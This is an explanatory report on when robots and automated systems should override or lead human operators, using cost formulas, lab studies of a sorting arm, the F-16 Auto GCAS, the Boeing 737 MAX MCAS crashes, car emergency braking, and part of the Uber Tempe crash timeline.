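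Let p be the probability that harm will follow if the robot does nothing. If it overrides and there was no danger, it causes a needless interruption, at cost C_false. If it doesn't override and the danger was real, the harm costs C_miss. The expected cost of overriding is (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of holding back is p × C_miss. Overriding is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

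Suppose a needless stop costs $20 in lost time and a collision costs $50,000. The robot should then stop whenever the chance of a collision is above 20 / 50,020, or about 1 in 2,500. This assumes that stopping always prevents the harm and never causes any, which is often untrue for a car with another close behind it.

With a threshold that low, most stops will be needless. Suppose that one run in 1,000 contains a real hazard, that the robot detects 80% of hazards, and that it stops needlessly in 1% of the harmless runs. In 100,000 runs:

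| | Robot stops | Robot doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Real hazard (100 runs) | 80 | 20 |
| No hazard (99,900 runs) | 999 | 98,901 |

Only 80 of the robot's 1,079 stops, about 7%, are needed. Still, 7% is far above the threshold of 0.04%, so stopping is the right decision each time. When the detector gives no alarm, the chance of a hazard is about 0.02%, which is below the threshold, so carrying on is also right.

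The override cuts the cost from $50 to about $10.20 a run. Without it, the 100 hazards cost $5 million. With it, the 20 missed hazards cost $1 million and the 999 needless stops cost about $20,000. Needless stops would have to cost about $4,000 each before the override stopped being worthwhile.

### Why people switch it off

An operator who makes 2,500 runs a year with this robot will see about 25 needless stops and two useful ones. Even the useful ones may look needless, because the collision doesn't happen. The operator also loses time at every stop, while most of the harm from a collision may fall on the employer or a bystander. Understandably, the operator may try to turn the override off.

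In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-Centred Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) pointed out that because collisions are rare, even a sensitive warning system will mostly give false alarms, and drivers may stop responding to its warnings. Drivers also switch off systems that work but feel unpleasant. Oh and colleagues give the example of lane-keeping systems, which some drivers disable because the car stays in its lane but bounces from one lane marking to the other.

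How often drivers keep these systems on depends on the system. Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2018), in *Crash Avoidance and Driver Assistance Technologies*, checked the settings of cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Systems that prevent frontal crashes were on in 93% of the cars that had them, but lane-keeping and lane-departure systems were on in only about half. A lane system may respond to small lapses many times on one journey, while emergency braking never activates on most journeys.

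A designer who expects people to switch the override off may do better with a less sensitive one. Suppose a second version of the robot detects only 60% of hazards but stops needlessly in 0.1% of harmless runs. If everyone leaves the override on, this version costs about $20 a run, twice as much as the first. But the cost returns to $50 a run for each operator who switches off the first version's override. If more than about a quarter of operators do so, and nobody switches off the second version's override, the less sensitive robot prevents more harm overall.

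### The F-16: an override that pilots accept

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, have lost track of which way is up, or have passed out in a hard turn. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control for a few seconds to prevent them.

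The system continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a terrain profile from a digital map. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the aircraft is clear (Thuloweit, *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*). It then returns control to the pilot.

Its designers set three requirements, in order of priority, which appear in an account by Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*:

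1. Do no harm. The system must not put the aircraft out of control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. Do not interfere. The pilot must be able to fly low, fight and fly in close formation without setting it off.
3. Prevent collisions.

Preventing collisions is the lowest priority of the F-16's collision-avoidance system because pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose, and a system that intervened early would make the aircraft useless for some missions. Waiting until the last instant also makes each intervention more likely to be needed, since a pilot who was aware of the danger would normally have pulled up by then. The racing drivers disliked a filter that intervened at the last moment, but abrupt interventions are acceptable when they are rare.

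The first requirement called for a lot of testing. By late 2010, the system had made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure, according to Shapiro. If the recoveries were independent trials, this record would suggest, with 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 0.2%. The record is less informative about situations the testers didn't think to try.

Published counts of saves differ slightly. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, from the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division repeated the higher figures in December 2026, when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get the system, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения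 столкновения с землей* (2026). The laboratory's page is undated, so its lower count may be older.

These numbers are plausible. Fabara (2012) reports 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths, or nearly two a year. Thirteen pilots in about 12 years is roughly one a year, from only part of the fleet. But nobody can be sure what a pilot would have done without the system. In the best-known case, in May 2016, a trainee passed out in a turn and the aircraft dived towards the ground. Shapiro describes the F-16 as recovering while "essentially pilotless". The trainee told Thuloweit that he woke up, saw the ground and began to pull up, by which time the automatic recovery had started. The trainee and the system probably both contributed, though he might have woken too late to recover the aircraft alone.

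A pilot can also cancel the recovery. This adds little risk in the cases where the system matters most, because the pilot is unconscious and can't cancel it. The risk is greater when the pilot is awake but disoriented and believes that the aircraft is level.

Auto GCAS can also fail when the equipment it relies on fails. In January 2026, Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea after the pilot reported a mission computer fault that left him unable to see his flight path or altitude. Taiwan's air force then asked for faster installation of Auto GCAS, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. But in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, saying that it takes its data from the same computer and can't act if that computer fails.

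### The 737 MAX: an override that acted on one bad sensor

On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could override the pilots by pushing the nose down while they were trying to hold it up. Boeing meant it to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the nose was high, and did not describe it as a crash-prevention system.

MCAS relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The aircraft had a sensor for this angle on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was far too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

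The pilots were conscious and resisted MCAS. They could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but it could push the nose down again five seconds after they released the switch. On the first flight, the captain countered it more than 20 times. Boeing had not described the system in the pilots' manual, so the crew did not know what was pushing the nose down.

Pilots could stop MCAS for good by cutting power to the motor it used. A crew had done this on the same aircraft the day before the first crash and landed safely. Before the second crash, the pilots also cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the backup wheel by hand.

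| | Auto GCAS | MCAS at the time of the crashes | MCAS after the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Predicted path touches the terrain | High reading from one sensor | High readings from two sensors that agree |
| When it ends | When the aircraft is clear of the ground | After about ten seconds, but it can start again | After one correction for each high-angle event |
| How the pilot can resist | Cancel the recovery | Interrupt it for a few seconds, or cut power to the motor | Pull back on the control column, which is always enough |

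The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), in *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, found that Boeing had early warning that pilots might respond too slowly if MCAS activated by mistake. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to such an activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing nevertheless kept assuming that airline pilots would react within four seconds.

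MCAS activated on one sensor's reading, as if that reading made danger certain, and Boeing treated a false activation as minor because it expected the pilots to correct it. But repeated false activations near the ground were as dangerous as the problem MCAS was supposed to address. When C_false is about as large as C_miss, the firing rule's threshold is about 50%, and a reading from a single sensor that can fail without warning is poor evidence that p is above that threshold.

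Extra sensors reduce this risk but don't remove it. In 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 with three angle-of-attack sensors twice pitched down in level flight, injuring more than 100 people. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau traced the dives to false data from one of the aircraft's three air-data units and a flaw in how the flight computers handled brief, repeated spikes in that data. For about two seconds, the aircraft did not respond when the captain pulled back on the sidestick. Designers therefore have to limit how far and how long an override can act, and how easily it starts.

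### Emergency braking in cars

Millions of cars have automatic emergency braking, so there are better statistics on it than on any fighter aircraft. The system uses cameras, radar or both to estimate the time to a collision. It usually warns the driver first and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond enough.

Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of Forward Collision Warning and Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems in Reducing Front-to-Rear Crash Rates*, compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without these systems. Cars with both a warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead 50% less often, and their rate of such crashes with injuries was 56% lower. Cars with only a warning ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the car's ability to brake without waiting for the driver.

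The systems have improved since. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with the US road-safety regulator, reported in January 2025 that the reduction had risen from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for model years 2021 to 2023. Pedestrians benefit less. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, Cicchino (2022) found that systems designed to detect pedestrians reduced crashes with them by about 27%, but made no measurable difference on unlit roads at night.

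Automatic braking can also cause harm. In Cicchino's 2017 study, cars with a warning and automatic braking were 20% more likely to be hit from behind. Some of that braking may have been necessary, since a car that stops sharply to avoid a real collision is also easier to hit. But cars sometimes brake needlessly too. In February 2022, the US regulator opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of sudden braking with nothing in the way, or about one complaint for every 6,000 cars. Most drivers never file a complaint, so the true rate of false braking was probably higher, but these figures aren't enough to calculate it.

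In April 2024, the regulator issued a rule requiring automatic emergency braking on nearly all new cars and light trucks by September 2029. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph and detect pedestrians in daylight and in the dark. The regulator estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year. The rule also tests for false braking by requiring the car to drive over a steel plate and between two parked cars without braking hard. These two tests can catch an obvious fault, but they can't measure an error that occurs once in thousands of miles. In January 2025, the carmakers' main trade association asked a federal court to overturn the rule, partly because it considered the 62 mph requirement impractical with available technology. The requirements and the date may still change.

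### Who should have the last word?

If a robot can override a person, its designers must still decide whether the person can cancel the override. Billings (1997) argues in *Aviation Automation* that pilots should remain in command because they are responsible for the safety of the flight and so need the power to affect it. Inagaki (2006), in *Design of Human-Machine Interactions in Light of Domain-Dependence of Human-Centered Automation*, disputes that this applies everywhere. He points out that ordinary drivers have much less training than airline pilots and may have only moments to react, so a car may need authority that an airliner doesn't.

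With the earlier numbers, letting the operator cancel the robot's stops can lose more money than it saves. In 100,000 runs, the robot made 80 necessary stops and 999 needless ones, and the needless stops cost about $20,000 in total. An operator who correctly cancelled all 999 would save that $20,000, but also cancelling just one necessary stop would cause a collision costing $50,000. A person who is tired, rushed or looking at a narrow camera picture could easily make one such mistake.

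But the calculation depends on a needless stop costing only $20. Suppose the operator is driving the robot out of a burning building, and each needless stop costs $5,000 because the fire may reach it. The 999 needless stops would then cost almost $5 million, while the 80 useful ones would prevent only $4 million of damage, so the same detector would do more harm than good. The robot's software may be unable to detect the fire, but the operator knows about it, just as the operator in Trautman's lift example could tell that the crowd was about to move.

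Whether the robot should overrule the person therefore depends largely on what each is likely to know. The robot can usually use its distance sensor to predict more accurately whether the gripper will hit the box, while the person is usually a better judge of whether hitting it matters. The person's judgement should count for less if they can't act in time, or if the harm would fall on someone who hasn't agreed to the risk. An operator may reasonably choose to scrape a robot against a door frame, but has much less justification for driving it into a bystander.

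Aircraft makers have answered this question differently. On modern Airbus airliners in normal operation, the computers prevent the pilot from banking beyond 67 degrees, however hard the pilot pushes the stick. The Boeing 777 resists the pilot at its limits, but a pilot who pushes hard enough can exceed them. The Airbus design protects against a panicked or disoriented pilot. The Boeing design lets the pilot override a limit that is wrong for the situation, and the resistance warns the pilot that the plane is at a limit.

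Robot designers can use the same idea by making the robot stop by default and letting the operator continue only after a deliberate second action, such as holding down a separate button. This prevents an operator from cancelling a stop just by keeping the joystick pushed forward. The robot can then move only slowly, and it can still refuse to continue if a person is in its path. The cancellation should expire after that movement, so that an operator can nudge a chair aside without leaving the protection off for the rest of the shift.

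## How reliable must the robot be before it should lead?

The robot should lead when the work it saves outweighs the harm and extra work its errors cause, so no single reliability percentage fits every case. A robot that gets every third action wrong may still be worth supervising if a person can fix each mistake in half a minute, while a much more reliable robot may not be if its mistakes are hard to spot or impossible to undo. The two experiments that Lin and colleagues ran on their sorting arm provide most of the numbers for this comparison.

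### Sorting with faultless autonomy

The thirteen participants had an average age of 26, and most were experienced video-game players. They practised for up to ten minutes in each mode, then sorted the three objects twice in each, in random order. The robot's software made no errors, partly because the researchers had programmed in the locations of the objects and boxes beforehand.

| Average per task | Manual | Assistive | Supervisory |
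|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 116 s | 83 s | 44 s |
| Distance the gripper travelled | 4.5 m | 3.1 m | 1.9 m |
| Workload score | 65 | 37 | 7 |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 57 | 77 | 93 |
| Visual engagement | 71% | 63% | 48% |

The workload score comes from the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which higher scores mean more demanding work. Visual engagement is the share of task time participants spent looking at the relevant parts of the screen. Supervisory control was significantly faster and less demanding than the other two modes, and 12 of the 13 participants liked it best.

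They also looked away more. This did no harm here because nothing could go wrong, but with a fallible robot, looking away is how the out-of-the-loop problem starts.

### Sorting with planted errors

The same 13 people came back for the second experiment, which left out manual mode. Each task had six actions (three grasps and three placements). The researchers planted one, two or three errors among them, so the robot performed 83%, 67% or 50% of its actions correctly. In a sequence error, the robot chose the wrong object or box. In a grasp or placement error, it had the right target but missed the object or put it down slightly out of place. Participants had to notice the error and switch to manual control to correct it.

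Three sequence errors made the task take significantly longer in both modes, while three grasp or placement errors did so only in supervisory mode. Sequence errors generally took more physical effort to correct, because the operator had to move the arm to a different object or box instead of nudging it.

Participants failed 5 of 78 trials in assistive mode and 7 of 78 in supervisory mode, which is too small a difference to favour either. The supervisory trials contained 156 planted errors, and if each failed trial came from one missed error, participants caught about 95% of them. Supervisors of a real robot may do worse, because every trial in this experiment contained at least one error, which gave participants good reason to keep watching.

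Twelve of the 13 participants said they would prefer supervisory control if errors were only occasional. If errors were frequent, five preferred manual control and five still preferred supervisory control, one of them because they could "focus on other duties even if the robot is unreliable". In practice, most let the robot do five or six of the six actions and stepped in only to fix its mistakes, but when errors were frequent, some did four or five actions by hand.

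Twelve of the 13 were also more willing to use the robot's autonomy if it made grasp or placement errors than if it made sequence errors, which were harder to correct. Three disliked high autonomy because they found it tedious to switch to manual control for each correction.

A study of 13 people can show that one mode takes less than half as long as another, but it can't measure preferences precisely. If five out of 13 prefer something, the share among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 68%. The survey by Hagenow and colleagues showed that studies this small are typical of the field.

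### The break-even point

Without manual trials in the second experiment, Lin and colleagues could not observe how many errors it takes before a person does better alone. The first experiment allows an estimate. If the robot makes n errors per task and each takes c seconds to notice and fix, it saves time as long as

n × c < T_manual − T_robot

where T_manual is the time a person needs alone and T_robot is the time the robot needs when it makes no errors. On the sorting arm, the difference is 116 − 44 = 72 seconds. The paper does not give a time per error, so suppose that each takes 30 seconds. The robot can then make 72 / 30 = 2.4 errors per task before the person would be faster driving it.

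For a task with k actions, each with reliability r, the expected number of errors is k × (1 − r). The robot should therefore lead if

r > 1 − (T_manual − T_robot) / (k × c)

With six actions and 30 seconds per error, the minimum reliability is 60%. It depends heavily on how long a correction takes:

| Time to notice and fix one error | Errors allowed per task | Minimum reliability per action |
|---|---|---|
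| 15 s | 4.8 | 20% |
| 30 s | 2.4 | 60% |
| 60 s | 1.2 | 80% |
| 120 s | 0.6 | 90% |

Making errors easier to fix can therefore help as much as making them rarer. Lin and colleagues suggest a trackpad for small corrective movements. If the trackpad cut the time spent on each error from 30 seconds to 15, a robot that failed at half its actions would still be worth supervising.

If a task has three errors and each takes 30 seconds to correct, corrections take 90 seconds, so supervising would be 18 seconds slower than driving. That is close to the break-even point, so an even split of preferences is about what one would expect. This doesn't test the formula, because the 30 seconds are an assumption.

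The threshold also varies from person to person. Manual times had a standard deviation of 44 seconds, while supervised times hardly varied. For someone one standard deviation faster than average by hand, the robot saves only 28 seconds and needs to be about 84% reliable. For someone one standard deviation slower than average, it saves 116 seconds, and 36% reliability is enough.

Supervisory mode stays 39 seconds faster than assistive mode if the robot makes the same errors in both and they take equally long to fix. If each error takes 30 seconds to fix, assistive mode is faster only when the person's steering prevents more than 1.3 errors per task. This is plausible when the robot often picks the wrong object, because steering towards the right one makes that mistake less likely.

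*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) looked for a general threshold by combining 12 studies of automated aids, in work for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It estimated that an aid improves people's performance if it is right more than 65% of the time (95% confidence interval 39% to 72%). The similarity between this 65% and the 60% above is a coincidence. Those aids gave a person information and left the action to them, so a wrong answer could take only a moment to check, whereas a robot may already be holding the wrong object by the time someone notices its error.

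### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that someone notices every error and can put it right. In the second experiment, any error that slipped through was permanent. To allow for this, let m be the share of errors that people miss and L the cost of a missed error, in seconds. The robot should then lead while

n × [(1 − m) × c + m × L] < T_manual − T_robot

If the operator misses 5% of errors and each missed error takes ten minutes to sort out later, the average time lost per error rises from 30 seconds to 28.5 + 30 = 58.5 seconds. The number of errors the robot can make then falls from 2.4 to about 1.2, and its minimum reliability rises from 60% to about 80%. If a missed error could injure someone, L may be so large that time saved is the wrong measure. Such an error may also be too rare to appear in a study of 13 people.

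Corrections can fail as well. *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations* (2025) describes a robot that a person takes over remotely when something goes wrong, and lists the ways this recovery can fail. For example, the operator can make the robot collide with itself, and can avoid this only by watching the robot's position on the screen.

A supervisor can also cause failures by intervening when the robot is doing well. In *Body and Soul* (2026), an AI model called Astra supervised a robot policy from Xiaomi. Astra rescued 5 of the 9 tasks in which the robot alone had mistaken the order of steps or its own progress, but only 6 of the 20 in which it had gone for the wrong target. The supervised robot also failed 11 tasks that it had completed alone, and Astra had intervened in all of them. In three of these, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper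 closed, which prevented a second attempt. People may make different mistakes from Astra's, but a decision about whether the robot should lead needs to account for the harm from needless interventions, whoever supervises.

Finally, the formula counts how long the task takes, not how much of that time the person has to spend on it. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot learning to handle a test tube ran for 1,365 seconds and needed 42 seconds of intervention. On a task with a disk, it needed 21 seconds in 2,472. If ten such robots ran at once, one operator would be busy for between 8.5% and 31% of the time, depending on the task. This is a projection from a single robot, and it leaves out time spent watching for trouble. Even so, a robot slower than a person can be worth using if it leaves the person free for most of the job.

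### Reliability depends on the subtask and the setting

A robot's overall success rate is a poor guide to which parts of a task it should lead. In *Assistron*, Song, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the general-purpose policy π0.5 to help people tidy a table. The person said what to do, such as "put the grape in the drawer", and the robot moved towards the object by itself. When the policy was about to open or close the gripper and the wrist camera showed that the robot was close, the software paused the gripper and prompted the person to finish the grasp or release with a joystick.

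This is the reverse of Lin's assistive mode, in which the robot does the grasping. Both divisions make sense, because Lin's robot had the objects' exact positions and could grasp precisely, while Song's robot had to estimate positions from camera images. Song's robot usually moved toward the right object but often fumbled the contact.

Success on a whole task also falls quickly as the number of subtasks grows. In the simulated CALVIN kitchen, Zhou and colleagues found that π0.5 completed 91% of the subtasks it attempted but completed all five in a row only 63% of the time, which is about 0.91⁵. The 91% figure is more useful to a supervisor who can rescue the robot after each failure, and the 63% figure to someone who leaves it alone until it has finished.

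The same model performs very differently from one setting to another. The first row below comes from RoboArena, a benchmark of real-world tests that Song and colleagues cite, and the rest are Zhou and colleagues' own measurements:

| Setting | Success of π0.5 alone |
|---|---|
| RoboArena | 47% |
| Simulated kitchen, single subtasks | 91% |
| Simulated table, object at least 15 cm from its place in training | 23% |
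| Real arm, moving a marker off a plate | 50% |
| Real arm, closing a drawer | 25% |
| Real arm, opening a cabinet | 5% |

Zhou and colleagues used versions of π0.5 trained on different data for different environments, which accounts for some of the variation. Performance can also differ between two robots of the same model. *Bridging Handheld and Teleoperated Supervision for Contact-Rich Manipulation via State-Gated Experts* (2026) reports that a policy that inserted a pipe with 93.3% success did worse on a second arm of the same model. The paper attributes the drop to the known sensitivity of such policies to small differences in calibration and set-up, and suggests collecting new demonstrations on the second arm to recover performance.

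A buyer should measure reliability on their own robot, in their own building, one subtask at a time. Short tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If the robot succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts, its true reliability could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%, so the result doesn't establish whether the robot meets a threshold of 80%.

### Do newer studies with learned policies agree?

Lin's robot followed a fixed plan, and the researchers chose when it would fail. Learned policies fail less predictably, so the same conclusions may not hold for them. Song and colleagues tested their system on 17 beginners, and Zhou and colleagues later tested theirs on 14 people, 13 of whom also used the real arm.

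| | Robot alone | Person alone | Person and robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, average share of five subtasks completed | 13.7% | 96.3% | 91.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues, success in simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 44.0–75.0% |
| Zhou and colleagues, success on a real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 64.3–77.4% |

In both studies, the policy was far too unreliable to work alone on these tasks, but their results differ on whether people do better with its help than without it. The time limits probably explain part of the difference. Song's participants had seven minutes to rearrange the table. Zhou's participants had 50 seconds per task on the real arm, which they watched through a webcam, and they failed as soon as they knocked something over. In Zhou's simulated kitchen, tripling the operator's time raised success under manual control from 47% to 87% of subtasks.

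The closest match to Lin's supervisory mode is Zhou's takeover rule, under which the robot leads until the person touches the controls. On the real arm, this rule produced the highest success rate (77.4%), with the person in control 44% of the time. It also cut the workload score from 54 to 36, and none of the 13 participants ranked manual control first. The robot almost never succeeded alone, but letting it lead for about half of the job was still worthwhile because a few seconds of steering were often enough to get it going again. This agrees with Lin's finding that people tolerate errors they can easily correct.

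Song's results show why time alone can mislead. People took slightly longer with the robot's help (325 seconds, against 306 by joystick), so by the break-even formula they should have driven it themselves. But they were active for only 56.5% of that time, or about 183 seconds. That is 40% less than by joystick, a little short of the halving the paper claims. They reported less mental and physical effort with the robot's help and preferred it for future use, but they trusted it less than the joystick.

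The newer work also suggests that the threshold depends on the person. In Song's study, the robot saved more time for participants who were slow with the joystick. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026), software that corrected people's movements helped beginners succeed more often at tasks such as threading a nut, and mainly made experienced operators more efficient. Zhou and colleagues also tested a man with quadriplegia who was an expert at driving robot arms. With help, he was about 16% faster on the real arm and succeeded just as often, but he found manual control less work and preferred it.

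None of these studies directly repeats Lin's comparison. People could not correct the robot's movements in the robot-alone condition, but they could steer whenever they liked in the other conditions. Few studies have tested how well a person supervises a learned policy that is right 95% of the time and so seldom needs correction.

### Relying on the robot too much or too little

Even if a designer knows the break-even point, operators may not act on it. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* reports that people may keep depending on an automated aid after its reliability falls below about 75%, even when they would do better to ignore it. Under-use is common too. In experiments described in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, an aid improved people's judgements, but by much less than it could have.

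People don't judge a robot only by how well it performs. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), participants took a real robot through a slalom course while its reliability rose and fell. Drops in reliability affected how much people trusted the robot and when they switched modes, but trust depended more on the participants' own actions than on the robot's performance. Song's participants likewise rated the assisted system as quicker than the joystick, although it was slightly slower.

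Departing from the formula isn't always a mistake. The participant who wanted to get on with other duties was considering a benefit that the formula leaves out, and the five who stayed with supervisory control despite frequent errors may have thought that doing less work was worth a few extra seconds. A person is clearly relying on the robot too much only if they would change their mind once they knew how often it fails and what the consequences are.

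How a robot moves can help people judge when to step in. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), 60 people supervised pick-and-place trials. When the robot's motion was predictable or made its goal clear, they were more sensitive to possible failures by a highly competent robot than by an incompetent one. This is encouraging because supervisors tend to miss a competent robot's rare errors, but each condition had only ten people.

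Lin and colleagues suggest displaying how likely the robot is to succeed, so the operator can decide before each action whether to let it lead. They did not test this, and evidence from automated aids is discouraging. In *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, people used the aid inefficiently whether it presented its judgements as raw signal levels, confidence ratings or verbal descriptions. A display may work better if it also shows how much time an error usually adds, because the operator needs both numbers to decide.

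## How do rare, costly failures change the choice?

A robot that completes 99.9% of its runs correctly may still be a bad choice to lead if the harm from one failure outweighs the benefit of thousands of good runs. On the sorting arm, errors were frequent but did little harm, so average reliability was a fair guide. But average reliability mostly measures performance on ordinary runs, so when a few edge cases cause most of the harm, the choice depends instead on how often each mode mishandles those cases.

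### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A robot carries heavy loads around a building. Once in 1,000 runs, it meets an edge case, such as a sheet of glass leaning across a corridor or someone on a ladder. If it mishandles the edge case, the damage costs $50,000.

In manual mode, the operator's time costs $10 a run, and the operator mishandles 20% of edge cases. In supervisory mode, the person's time costs only $2 a run. The robot mishandles 90% of edge cases, but the supervisor catches half of those mistakes, which leaves 45%. The expected cost of a run is

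cost = b + p × m × L

where b is the cost of the person's time, p is the chance of an edge case, m is the share of edge cases that end badly, and L is the loss each time.

- Manual: 10 + 0.001 × 0.20 × 50,000 = $20
- Supervisory: 2 + 0.001 × 0.45 × 50,000 = $24.50

Manual control is cheaper overall than supervisory control, even though the person's time costs five times as much. This is hard to see from the success rates, which are 99.98% for manual runs and 99.955% for supervised runs, a difference of one run in 4,000.

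The two modes break even when the extra time costs as much as the extra losses:

L = (10 − 2) / (0.001 × (0.45 − 0.20)) = $32,000

If a mishandled edge case costs less than $32,000, the robot should lead. If edge cases were twice as common, the break-even loss would halve to $16,000. The result also depends on the supervisor's attention. If the supervisor caught 60% of the robot's mistakes instead of 50%, the cost of supervisory mode would fall to $20, the same as manual.

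The people running the robot may not notice that they have chosen the more expensive mode. If they make 500 supervised runs a year, they have about an 80% chance of seeing no mishandled edge case that year, in which case supervisory mode appears to cost $2 a run.

A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $50,000 also has the same expected cost as a certain loss of $50. A large company can treat the two as equal, but a small one might not survive losing $50,000, so it has reason to prefer the mode that mishandles fewer edge cases, even when the loss is somewhat below the break-even point.

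### How many clean runs are enough?

The example assumes that the robot's failure rate is known. In practice, a buyer may know only that the robot hasn't failed yet. Surgeons have the same problem with complications they have never seen, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula for it, often called the rule of three. If there are no failures in n runs, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n.

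The rule follows from the chance of a clean record. If the robot fails in a share p of its runs, the chance of n clean runs in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If p is the failure rate per trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5% when pn is about 3. A robot with a failure rate above 3/n therefore has a more than 95% chance of failing at least once in those trials.

To exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 runs without a failure, or about 4,700 runs in total if the robot fails once. A shorter test can easily miss a serious flaw. The robot in the example mishandles 90% of edge cases without a supervisor, yet it has a 41% chance of completing 1,000 test runs without a failure.

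Testers can learn faster by staging edge cases. If the robot gets past 60 staged obstacles without a mistake, its failure rate on obstacles of that kind is probably below 5%. The robot would need about 60,000 ordinary runs to meet that many by chance. But staging only covers obstacles the testers thought of.

The rule also holds only if future runs resemble the test runs. A summer without failures is little evidence that a robot will work reliably on icy pavements, and a software update may introduce a failure that the old version didn't have.

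3/n is a ceiling on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, so putting it into the cost formula can overstate the expected loss. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such cautious limits can backfire in decision calculations. Suppose a new robot has made 300 clean runs and an older one 30,000, and a failure of either costs $50,000. Even if the two are equally safe, the ceiling gives an expected loss of $500 a run for the new robot and $5 for the old one, simply because the old one has made more runs. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that the pessimism compounds when someone combines several such limits, as a designer would for a robot, its supervisor and an override.

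The first of these papers recommends starting from what is already known and updating it with new data. For example, if similar robots fail about once in 1,000 runs, a designer could count that experience as 1,000 runs with one failure and add the new robot's 300 failure-free runs. The estimate is then one failure in 1,300 runs, or an expected cost of about $38 a run.

### Adding an override

Suppose the company fits the load-carrying robot with a protective override that catches 80% of the failures that would otherwise remain. Its needless stops cost $0.20 a run on average. The override removes most of the loss from edge cases in both modes:

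- Supervisory: 2 + 0.20 + 22.50 × 0.2 = $6.70
- Manual: 10 + 0.20 + 10 × 0.2 = $12.20

Supervisory mode is now much cheaper, because edge cases were its main weakness.

This result depends on the override detecting what the robot misses. Suppose the override uses the same camera and object-recognition software as the robot. If the software doesn't recognise a sheet of glass, the robot drives towards it and the override doesn't stop it. If the override therefore catches only 20% of the robot's failures, supervisory mode costs 2 + 0.20 + 22.50 × 0.8 = $20.20. The operator's failures have different causes, such as looking away from an obstacle that the software does recognise, so suppose the override still catches 80% of those.

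| Expected cost per run | Manual | Supervisory |
|---|---|---|
| No override | $20.00 | $24.50 |
| Override catches 80% of remaining failures | $12.20 | $6.70 |
| Override shares the robot's blind spots | $12.20 | $20.20 |

Manual control with the override is now the cheapest option. The $12.20 estimate may be too low, since the operator will also miss some obstacles that the software can't recognise. But even if the override caught only 20% of the operator's failures, manual mode would cost $18.20 and still be the cheapest.

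The company could hire a second supervisor. If this person caught half of everything that got past the first supervisor and the override, the cost of supervisory mode would fall from $20.20 to $11.20, plus the second person's wages. The second supervisor would probably catch less than half, because two people watching the same screen both miss what it doesn't show, and each may rely on the other to pay attention. Giving the override its own sensor, such as an ultrasonic one that detects glass, could bring the cost down to $6.70, plus the price of the sensor.

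In this example, independent sensing helps more than another watcher. To find out whether an override is independent enough, testers should measure how often it catches hazards that the robot has missed. An override that detects 99% of all obstacles can still miss most of the ones the robot misses, because the same obstacles may be hard for both to detect.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving software, and Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives a detailed timeline.

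The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Uber had also not designed it to account for people crossing away from a marked crossing.

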